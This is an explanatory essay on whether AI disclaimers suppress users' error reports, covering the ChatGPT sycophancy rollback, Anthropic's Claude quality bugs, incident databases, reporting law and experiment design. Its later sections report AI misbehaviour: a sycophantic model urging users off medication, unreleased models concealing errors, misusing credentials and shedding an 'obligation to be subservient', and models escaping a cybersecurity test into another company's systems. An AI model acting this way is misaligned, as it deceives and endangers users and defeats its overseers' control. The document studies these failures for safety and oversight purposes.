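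The method doesn't require a high r, but it still depends on n. The researchers point out that a user can be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one. A disclaimer might also make users' follow-up messages milder, as the airline's warning did with passengers' ratings. If so, these signals would weaken along with reports.

More signals don't guarantee earlier detection either. Suppose one in ten users who notice an error complains to the chatbot, and the developer's software catches half of those complaints. That gives 300 signals a day, five times the number of reports. If the software also flags 1% of all answers for unrelated reasons, such as a user's bad mood, it adds 10,000 false alarms a day. The bad update would then raise the daily total from 10,300 to 10,450, an increase of only about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 for the error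 reports. This comparison favors the reports, because it ignores that some of them would be mistaken too.

Software detects feedback less reliably in everyday chats than in the coding assistant's logs. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. In short extracts that always ended with feedback, it found 69% of the feedback.

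Liu and colleagues found that praise was also misleading, because users sometimes praised a model for going along with an improper request or to encourage it to do something harmful. They used complaints to write better answers, then trained models on those answers. The training helped with short questions written for a test, but not with longer, more complex ones. A developer could still have someone read the angriest messages to look for faults.

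### What users contributed at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies have published accounts of failures that got past their own tests. The first is the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

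OpenAI had plenty of other evidence before the release. The update generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, based on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it.

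User feedback therefore supported the release and then helped to reverse it. This is probably because the trial measured what people liked, while people who complained after the release described what was wrong, such as ChatGPT encouraging users to stop taking their medicines.

OpenAI does not say how much complaints contributed relative to its other signals, but it thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this" in an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) call users' feedback essential and argue that OpenAI noticed the problem because so many people posted about it on Twitter.

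Anthropic's bugs in 2025 were harder to see. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's log of the incident, describes one that worsened a small percentage of answers from its model Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August. A separate bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic said "detailed community reports" helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

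The first bug lasted more than three weeks while its effect was small, and another six days or so after its effect grew. This is consistent with the arithmetic if detection depended on reports, but one case can't confirm that it did, and the second bug may also have drawn attention to the first. Users disagreed about the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* describes some who suspected the company of deliberately limiting performance and others who blamed users for overly long conversations or for letting their own code become too complex. A user who believed the second explanation would have had little reason to send a report.

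A similar episode in spring 2026 shows more clearly what Anthropic's tests missed. It involved three changes to products including Claude Code, the company's programming assistant:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
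| An instruction to write shorter answers made its code worse | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated internal experiments helped to hide it. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic had also tested for weeks the instruction to write shorter answers and found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

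Anthropic said that users who had sent details through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems." Its admission that its own tests had missed the faults is unflattering and therefore easier to believe than its praise of users, since a company has some reason to be gracious to customers after a failure like this.

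More complaints might not have brought a quicker fix. The backlash was already large enough to make the news when *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) appeared on 14 April, nine days before the company announced its findings. Fortune (2026) later reported that users had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. A precise report of one fault was probably more useful than many complaints that Claude had become worse.

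Complaints can also rise without the company finding a fault. In 2024, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber*, users complained that Claude had deteriorated. Anthropic replied that it had not changed the model and that its investigation had found no widespread problem. It asked anyone who noticed something specific to use the thumbs-down button. A developer might therefore wait for more evidence before treating a rise in complaints as a failure, and halving r would make that wait longer.

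These cases are good evidence that user reports help detect failures, because users revealed faults that tests, expert reviewers and employees had missed or underrated. They are weaker evidence about disclaimers. Most of these users were complaining that a product had got worse or had alarmed them, and a disclaimer is least likely to discourage such complaints. Many of those complaining about Claude Code also depended on it for their work. Neither company's account covers isolated errors such as a wrong train time.

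### Combining individual reports

Dai and colleagues believe that developers were lucky with sycophancy, because almost everyone could see it and it produced funny or shocking screenshots that spread quickly. A fault that affects a small group, or that nobody would bother to post about, may never attract that attention. They contrast the rapid reversal of the sycophantic update with the less decisive public response to accounts of ChatGPT feeding users' delusions over weeks of conversation. That problem was harder to fix, but they suspect it also mattered that people described it in long individual Reddit stories, which did not make a pattern visible.

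Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences to an administrator. The administrator decides in advance which patterns would call for action, then analyses the reports together over time. This role could fall to the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A hospital might learn from doctors' comments that an AI note-taking tool tends to make errors with medicines taken on a schedule, then warn its staff and tell the maker. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

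One reason to combine reports is that a single bad experience may be a fluke. When COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in some vaccinated patients. Later analysis of reports in the US vaccine database helped show that the added risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

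Answering each complaint separately doesn't have the same effect. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from them. An AI company could make the same mistake with the drug doses. If five reports reached five different employees over 83 days, each employee might correct one answer without realising that the fault was still affecting 20 answers a day.

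Dai and colleagues admit that reports are flawed data. People report problems but not successes, some may try to manipulate the results, and others won't know they can report. The developer may also ignore the findings. Different groups report at different rates, and some of these researchers developed an earlier method that handles this by assuming a limit on how much the rates vary.

A disclaimer could make that assumption false if it discouraged some kinds of reports much more than others. Suppose a new disclaimer halved reports of out-of-date answers but had no effect on complaints about rudeness. An administrator who relied on the report counts would conclude that out-of-date answers had become less common, and might reassign the people working on them to rudeness.

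## Whether expected errors reach incident databases and regulators

People outside the company can also learn of an error through public incident databases or reports that the law requires companies to file. A disclaimer might keep an error out of a database by making it seem too ordinary to publicise. It might also keep the error from regulators if the law excuses companies from reporting harms they have already announced, as some laws on medical products do.

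### How the databases collect cases

Researchers mostly use three collections of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a case to one of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID), which encourages people to submit an event even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. Editors then decide what to admit. Experts disagree about what counts as AI or as harm from it, so the editors follow rules that they expand as new kinds of cases arrive.

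A "report" in the AI Incident Database is usually a published account, such as a news article, and one incident can have several. The database shows which publications supply the most reports and how long after each incident the first one appeared. A user's thumbs-down stays with the company, so an error normally enters the database only if a journalist or someone else finds it interesting enough to write about publicly.

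The second collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also relies on people to review cases. It defines an incident as a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" that becomes public. The third, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, gathers cases automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). It added more than sixty in June and July 2025. If it has added about 30 a month since September 2024, its projected total for December 2026 is roughly 1,500. By comparison, the imaginary chatbot in the earlier examples makes 20,000 errors in one day.

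### Which failures get in

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers the 499 incidents in the combined AIID and AIAAIC databases in which generative AI was at fault. The researchers left out the OECD's monitor because nobody reviews its entries by hand. For each incident, they recorded who was harmed, the kind of harm and what went wrong. Two researchers classified a tenth of the cases together and the rest separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

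When an account did not make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, harm was assumed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, the decision was treated as a mistake. The data may therefore overstate how much harm occurred.

The table shows some of the causes they found. One incident could have several.

| Cause | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud or fake pornography | 198 | 40% |
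| Problems with how developers collected or used data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination (false claims presented as fact) | 56 | 11% |
| Professional use without proper checking | 23 | 5% |
| Unclear information about what the model can do | 3 | 1% |

Hallucination, the closest match to the mistakes that a chatbot's footer warns about, accounts for only one incident in nine. Even some of those incidents did not depend on users being willing to report them. Several involved false information presented in court. A lawyer who has filed invented cases has little reason to publicise it, so the judge or the other side probably exposed most of these errors. Li and colleagues also classed such cases as improper use, because the person who filed the false information was held partly responsible for not checking it.

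Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system. This is consistent with the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the AIID's cases. The tracker tags 51% of incidents as intentional and lists making deepfake videos as the most common purpose of the systems involved. A woman who finds her face in a fake video has never seen the disclaimer in the footer of the program that made it, so the disclaimer can't have discouraged her from complaining.

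An earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents found instead that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI. The earlier study's use of language models to classify the incidents may also have contributed.

Li and colleagues warn that their data probably do not reflect the kinds or frequency of real harms. People may over-report sensational subjects that the public understands, such as deepfake impersonation. Companies have little incentive to publish problems they find during design and testing. Harms that build up slowly also tend to be missing, because both databases define an incident as a single event.

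Li and colleagues also point out that people may hide their use of AI at school or work when they don't have permission, which is another obstacle to error reports. An employee who secretly used a chatbot for a client's figures and then found a mistake in them couldn't complain publicly without admitting to using it.

### Why the databases can't measure the effect of disclaimers

The databases do not count how often people use each product, so their incident counts cannot show which product has the higher incident rate. Suppose a chatbot with a disclaimer footer has 12 recorded incidents in one billion answers, and one without a footer has 24 in three billion. The chatbot with the footer has half as many recorded incidents but a higher rate, at 12 per billion answers compared with 8.

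The entries also rarely describe the notice the user saw. A news article about a chatbot's false claim may not mention the notice, and the company may have changed the wording since. Nearly all major chatbots carry some notice, so there are few products without one for comparison.

A disclaimer could also make errors less newsworthy. "Chatbot gives wrong train time" is a weak story, and perhaps a weaker one if the company has always said that the chatbot makes mistakes. In that case, a disclaimer would reduce the number of database entries even if users reported just as many errors to the company. This is a guess about how journalists choose stories, and they might be just as keen to report that a company had used small print to excuse its errors.

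There are also too few relevant cases to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Suppose the 56 hallucination incidents came equally from two groups of products with the same use and the same error rates. If a disclaimer had halved one group's incidents from 28 to 14, the gap between the groups would be about 2.2 standard deviations (14 ÷ √42). That would be only just distinguishable from chance, even in this unrealistically clean comparison.

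The records would be more useful if editors saved the exact notice, where it appeared and which version of the product the person was using. Editors could also record who first noticed the error and whether anyone had told the company before the story became public. The last field matters most for r, the share of noticed errors that users report, because it would reveal errors that users noticed but didn't report. FLARE-AI, the single reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed, could collect some of this information from the person making the report, but only the developer could supply the number of uses.

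With these fields, researchers could compare the time from incident to first report for products with different notices, but only for errors that somebody eventually made public.

### Failures that no user could have seen

Some failures never reach users. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the cases arose during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. The models concealed errors, misused credentials and moved files online, among other things. One case involved removing an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini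 (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

When failures like these happen, the system has no users, so n (the share of errors that users notice) is zero and no disclaimer could have affected whether the failures came to light. Public databases hardly cover failures before release, which make up only 2% of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's classification.

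The same kinds of behaviour could occur in a released product, and users would notice some more easily than others. Someone might come across a private file that an agent had put online, or the owner of a misused password might see an unfamiliar login. But an agent that hides an error from its user also removes the evidence the user would need to report it. A footer advising people to check the agent's work might help a little, if the evidence is somewhere the user can look.

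An incident during testing can also affect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test of their cybersecurity skills and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the EU's AI Office. They argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

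OpenAI chooses what to publish under its framework, so its disclosures are not a complete record. Regulators can also ask companies about incidents directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### How a drug label changes a deadline

In the United States, a drug maker must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days about any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Under the rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, serious side effects include those that cause death, a hospital stay or lasting disability. A side effect is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it.

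A company still sends the FDA an individual report of a serious side effect that is on the label, but it can hold the report for its next periodic submission. These submissions cover each quarter for the first three years after approval and each year after that, and they are due within 30 days of the end of a quarter or 60 days of the end of a year. The FDA could therefore learn of a listed side effect about four months after the company did, or about 14 months for an older drug, instead of 15 days.

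Announcing a side effect doesn't stop reports of it from being recorded, but it can delay them considerably. Some patients also don't report side effects they have read about, so the company has no report to pass on.

Under the rule, if a label mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. If the label mentions only strokes in general terms, inflammation of the brain's blood vessels is unexpected because it is more specific. By this standard, "AI can make mistakes" would not make any particular failure expected. An AI company would have to name the failure, for instance by warning that the chatbot sometimes gives children's doses for adults.

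### Expected errors in EU device law

The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices normally requires manufacturers to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner if someone has died or the public is in serious danger. It exempts expected side effects from individual reporting if the manufacturer has clearly documented them in the product information, quantified them in the technical documentation, and made them subject to "trend reporting".

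In trend reporting, a manufacturer tells the authorities about a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of expected side effects. It must do this only if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may expose people to unacceptable risk. The manufacturer decides in advance how it will test for a rise and over what period.

A second regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), covers laboratory tests on samples such as blood and is the closest legal parallel to an AI disclaimer. Its reporting exemption applies to "expected erroneous results", such as a test's known rate of missed infections. The manufacturer must document and quantify these errors in both the product information and the technical documentation, and must report any significant increase over the stated rate.

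A footer such as "AI can make mistakes" would not meet these conditions because it gives no error rate. A notice that a program misses 2% of tumours in tissue samples might meet them if the program counted as a laboratory test and its maker monitored the rate. The law thus rewards specific warnings, which would also help users most.

The exemption has a weakness because a manufacturer can detect a trend only in the errors it hears about. Suppose 10,000 ill people take a test each month and it misses 2% of them, or 200. A faulty batch raises this to 3%, or 300. If doctors reported every missed case, the increase would be about seven standard deviations. If they report only one in ten, the count rises from 20 to 30, or about 2.2 standard deviations. If the published error rate also makes doctors half as likely to report, the count rises from 10 to 15, or about 1.6 standard deviations, which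 the manufacturer could easily attribute to chance.

These numbers are illustrative, and a manufacturer can supplement the reports it receives with its own studies. But a fall in r does more damage under such an exemption, because the authorities no longer receive a report of each serious case and rely on the manufacturer to notice that the total has changed.

Both regulations partly protect against this. Member states must encourage patients, users and health professionals to send reports to the authorities, who pass them on to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer replies that an event was expected, it must explain why, and the authority can reject the explanation and demand a full report. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it. These rules don't help if the patient and the doctor both assume that the error is too well known to mention.

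### Whether AI laws exempt announced errors

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly causes outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. It contains no exception for errors that the company had announced.

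The draft guidance also seems to cover expected errors. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour can all count as incidents or malfunctions. A hospital system with a published error rate could therefore still cause a reportable incident if one of its errors killed a patient.

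But under the Act as adopted in 2024, makers of AI systems that are themselves medical devices must report breaches of fundamental rights under the Act's own incident rules and injuries under the device regulations. Those regulations' exemption for documented side effects or erroneous results can therefore still apply to medical AI.

The start date for reporting is less clear than the definition. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement said that providers of high-risk systems would have to report serious incidents to national authorities from August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before that deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It moved the main obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems in products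 that other EU laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The bank still lists the incident guidance as a draft.

The postponement that Cuatrecasas describes covers the part of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. The duty to report incidents is in a later chapter, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply, because they determine which systems it covers. This is an inference from the Act's structure, and a regulator or court might read it differently.

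A separate duty applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This wording has no exception for expected events either.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model. Developers must report these incidents even if they warned users in advance. But they do not have to report one kind of expected behaviour, when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception.

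The seriousness threshold keeps far more chatbot errors from being reported to regulators than any exemption could. None of these laws would require a company to report the traveller's old timetable, with or without a disclaimer.

Disclaimers can still delay the reports that the law requires. Under the drug and device rules, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the event, and the company may learn of it from a user. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives dangerous drug doses, the first user report arrived after 17 days on average, or 33 if a disclaimer had halved r. Suppose the chatbot were a regulated device, that first report described a serious injury, and the company took 15 more days to file. The authorities might then hear of the injury after 32 days, or 48 if a disclaimer had halved r, and the company would have met its deadline either way.

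### How courts have treated disclaimers

Disclaimers helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings, soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it.

The court treated the warnings as one reason a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. It did not rule that a disclaimer always protects a company. It also found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters had no recoverable damages. Under Georgia law, Walters could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. That rule gives people a reason to report an error before they sue.

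In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

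The two rulings are compatible. In the Georgia case, a third party sued over a statement whose only reader did not believe it, whereas Moffatt was a customer who acted on what Air Canada's chatbot told him about the airline's fares. Air Canada also pointed to the correct policy elsewhere on its website, not to a notice that the chatbot could be wrong, so the case did not test a disclaimer like ChatGPT's footer. The ruling suggests that a tribunal may not expect customers to check one part of a company's website against another.

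By July 2026, PYMNTS was telling businesses that courts, regulators and insurers were making them pay for answers their chatbots had invented. A business that uses a chatbot for customer service therefore has reason to doubt that a general disclaimer will protect it.

### Whether liability gives companies a reason to seek reports

If a company has to pay for its chatbot's errors, early reports save it money. Suppose the chatbot misstates a fare policy and two customers a week win claims of $600 each. A user's report that gets the error fixed ten weeks sooner saves the company $12,000. If a disclaimer defeated half the claims, the same report would save only $6,000. By this reasoning, the more a disclaimer protects a company in court, the less the company gains from hearing about errors, although it would still want to fix them to avoid losing customers.

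Liability can also make companies reluctant to receive error reports. Once someone has complained about a false statement, the company can no longer easily argue that it did not know. This could matter in a defamation case, which may depend on whether the company knew the statement was false or was careless about it. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer a footer that tells users to check answers over one that asks them to report errors. But neither ruling shows that any company has made this choice, and ignoring complaints could also make a company look careless.

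Lawmakers have dealt with part of this problem. Under the US drug rule, a report to the FDA is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. According to act legal, the European Commission takes a similar position on incident reports about general-purpose AI models. But these protections cover what a company sends to a regulator, not the complaints it receives from users. Drug makers also have to review safety information from any source and keep records for ten years of every side effect they learn about, which makes it harder to overlook a complaint.

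## How a live product could test the effect

No published experiment appears to have randomly shown an AI disclaimer to some users and not others, then counted the error reports from each group. Bo and colleagues came close when they gave half the students in a database course a tutor that added reminders to its answers. But they did not count error reports, and because such reports are so rare, 199 students would have been too few to detect a change.

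*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a test in people's own use of chatbots. Participants saw warnings on flagged answers in one phase but not in the other. The researchers checked whether the user's next message asked for sources, fact-checked a claim, or challenged or corrected the chatbot. Such messages were more common when the warnings were visible, but the comparison included only 40 participants, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .321).

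A language model classified the messages. On a sample where two researchers had agreed, it matched them 86.7% of the time on this broad category but only 60% on the user's specific action. The study therefore can't reliably separate users who corrected an error from those who asked for a source. None of these messages was a report to the company.

Meta has run a live experiment that counted rare user reactions, though it varied the model rather than the disclaimer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, randomly assigned Meta AI chatbot users to three versions of a model, with at least a million prompts in each group. They counted "Love" reactions, which users normally gave to about 0.1% of messages. The two new versions received 9.7% and 28% more of these reactions than the standard version.

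If each group had exactly a million prompts, the 9.7% increase would mean about 1,097 reactions instead of 1,000, a difference of only 2.1 standard deviations. A large company can run such a test on error reports, but it needs a lot of answers to detect a modest effect.

### The groups to compare

A company could assign each account at random to one of five groups:

| Group | Text under the answer |
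|---|---|
| No notice | None |
| Disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." |
| Invitation | "Help improve this app by leaving feedback." |
| Disclaimer and invitation | Both sentences |
| Specific warning | "Train times may be out of date.", under answers about trains only |

Comparing the first four groups would show whether the disclaimer and the invitation each have an effect, and whether the invitation changes the disclaimer's effect. The invitation comes from the sample notices in Kelley and colleagues' survey. It doesn't mention mistakes, whereas "Tell us if an answer is wrong" would also be a mild warning. Many current footers also tell people to double-check answers, which may shift responsibility to the user, so a company with such a footer would want a sixth group to test it.

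The specific warning appears only under answers about trains, so the company should compare those answers with answers about trains in the other groups.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, give a reason to expect specific and general notices to work differently. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. People who saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" trusted it slightly less and said they were slightly less likely to use it again, but the warning did not reliably change how right they thought they had been in the dispute.

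The plain banner didn't mention errors, so the study didn't quite test a general warning against a specific one. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether notices such as "may make mistakes" have similar limits.

Everything else about reporting should stay the same across the groups. Frik and colleagues described the feedback tools of 32 AI products along 16 dimensions, including where users enter the form, its icons and its wording. If the invitation came with a larger button, the company couldn't tell whether the invitation or the button had increased reports.

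### Why a count of reports would mislead

If a notice makes people less likely to return, as the specific banner might, the company will receive fewer reports because people use the product less. The notice could also change which users stay, so reports from later weeks would come from a different mix of people in each group. At Meta, a share of thumbs-down ratings ten percentage points higher on a new user's first day was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week.

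Dividing reports by the number of turns doesn't solve the problem. In the logs of Google's coding assistant, *Reading Between the Lines* found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns and neutral ones about four. Suppose a notice prompts a user to check an answer and then argue with the chatbot, which extends the conversation from four turns to ten. If the user sends one report either way, the rate still falls from one in four turns to one in ten.

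Clicks can increase without providing more information. When Meta's researchers trained a model too strongly to attract Love reactions, it began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" An invitation could similarly draw clicks from people who have nothing to report, and a disclaimer could lead people to report correct answers.

A better main outcome is the number of valid reports per error. Independent reviewers would check a random sample of answers from each group, without knowing which notice the user had seen or whether they had complained. They would also check the reports and discard those about correct answers. The company should count reports from every channel, such as thumbs-down clicks, forms and e-mails to support, because a notice might only move people from one channel to another.

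The number of valid reports per error equals n × r, so it can stay the same while n rises and r falls. To measure n separately, the company could ask a sample of users whether they had noticed anything wrong with a particular answer. It should also ask about some correct answers, so that users can't infer an error from being asked. It should wait until users have had time to report on their own, perhaps two days, because asking invites them to report.

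To detect a rise in n from 50% to 55%, the company would need about 1,560 replies about wrong answers in each group, which would take about 6,250 requests per group if a quarter of users replied. Those who reply may be more attentive than those who don't. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns of this kind of selection bias in voluntary surveys of ChatGPT users.

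The number of valid reports per error is a safer test than r, though r is useful for explaining the result. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may still notice different errors, so r can fall even if the disclaimer discourages nobody from reporting.

### How many answers and errors the test needs

The number of observations needed in each group is approximately:

M = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

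Here p₁ is the reporting rate without the disclaimer and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

Users of the coding assistant rated 0.6% of turns. To detect a one-fifth fall in that rate, to 0.48%, a company would need about 58,500 turns per group. If it instead measured the share of errors that users report, it would need about 6,700 errors per group to detect a fall from 5% to 4%. To detect whether the invitation changes the disclaimer's effect by one percentage point, it would need about 13,500 errors in each of the four groups.

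If 2% of answers are wrong, reviewers would have to read about 335,000 answers per group to find 6,700 errors. Users may also report far fewer than 5% of errors. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, they reported 0.3%. Detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.24% would take about 117,000 errors per group, which reviewers would have to find among 5.9 million answers. With five equal groups, the chatbot would produce enough answers in about a month, but reviewers could not check them all.

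The company could instead check every report and a random sample of the other answers. A sample of 20,000 answers per group would contain about 400 errors, enough to estimate the total number of errors to within about 10%. This uncertainty would make the estimate of reports per error less precise, so the experiment would have to be somewhat larger than the size the formula gives.

These sample sizes also assume that every observation is independent, but some people click feedback buttons often and others never do. Let k be the number of turns per user and ρ the correlation between one user's turns, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if each person either always or never reports. The company must multiply the sample by:

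1 + (k − 1) × ρ

The coding assistant's users averaged about 97 turns each over nine weeks. The table shows how this clustering by user affects the 58,500 turns, using illustrative values of ρ.

| ρ | Multiplier | Turns per group | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 58,500 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 115,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.05 | 5.8 | 339,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.2 | 20.2 | 1,182,000 | 12,200 |

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test in which 1,328 users were assigned to one version of an assistant and 1,346 to another. The assistant responded to a request for a human by routing the user to one in 5.60% of turns with the old version and 3.08% with the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 0.9 to 4.1 points, about as wide as it would be if each user had contributed a single turn, so any further turns seem to have added almost no precision.

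Measuring reports per error reduces this problem. Someone who takes 97 turns with a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time encounters only about two errors, so even a ρ of 0.2 would raise the required number of errors by about a fifth.

### A laboratory version with planted errors

Researchers without access to a product could plant errors, so that they know which answers are wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) already provides much of what such an experiment needs. In that study, 577 American adults each saw ten demonstrations of an AI tool that turned written instructions into diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the diagrams were wrong, and the errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

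Before each demonstration, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning $0.10 for a correct guess. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Participants had reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth, because any other bid could only make them miss a good deal or overpay.

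The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both drops were statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones ($0.23 against $0.25), although the researchers had expected them to.

If the tool kept succeeding as often as it did in the demonstrations, a chance to use it would be worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a difference of $0.20. Participants' bids differed by only $0.06. However, they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool.

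The experiment shows that people respond to planted errors, but it included no disclaimer and didn't count error reports. Participants watched errors in work done for a hypothetical person, so the errors did them little harm. They also saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, so the experiment barely tested whether they would notice errors themselves.

In an adapted version, researchers could ask people to plan a journey with a chatbot and pay them for each correct train time. Every participant would have a feedback button and a real timetable, but only half would see the disclaimer. The researchers would not mention errors until the end, when they would go through the answers and ask each participant which ones they had thought were wrong at the time.

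People would probably report more errors in a study than at home. If they reported 30% of planted errors without a disclaimer and 24% with one, the researchers would need about 860 errors per group. With three errors per person and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between the same person's reports, that comes to about 460 people per group.

Varying the error rate would also be useful. People who have seen five wrong answers out of ten hardly need a notice to expect mistakes, so a disclaimer that works by changing expectations should have its largest effect when errors are rare.

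Even so, the laboratory result would show only how a disclaimer affects people who have agreed to join a study and are paid for correct answers. Outside researchers have few ways to test the effect in a live product. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that on closed social media platforms they can use only functions open to any user, such as posting, messaging or advertising. None of these would let them change a chatbot's footer. They could perhaps ask volunteers to install a browser extension that hides the footer for half of them and records clicks on the feedback button.

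### Planted errors, missing warnings and the passage of time

A live test should use only the errors that the product already makes, because a planted error could cause someone to miss a train or take the wrong dose of a medicine. A laboratory study can plant errors without this risk if the tasks are harmless and the researchers explain the deception afterwards. Anthis and colleagues had ethics approval and participants' consent, and debriefed the participants at the end.

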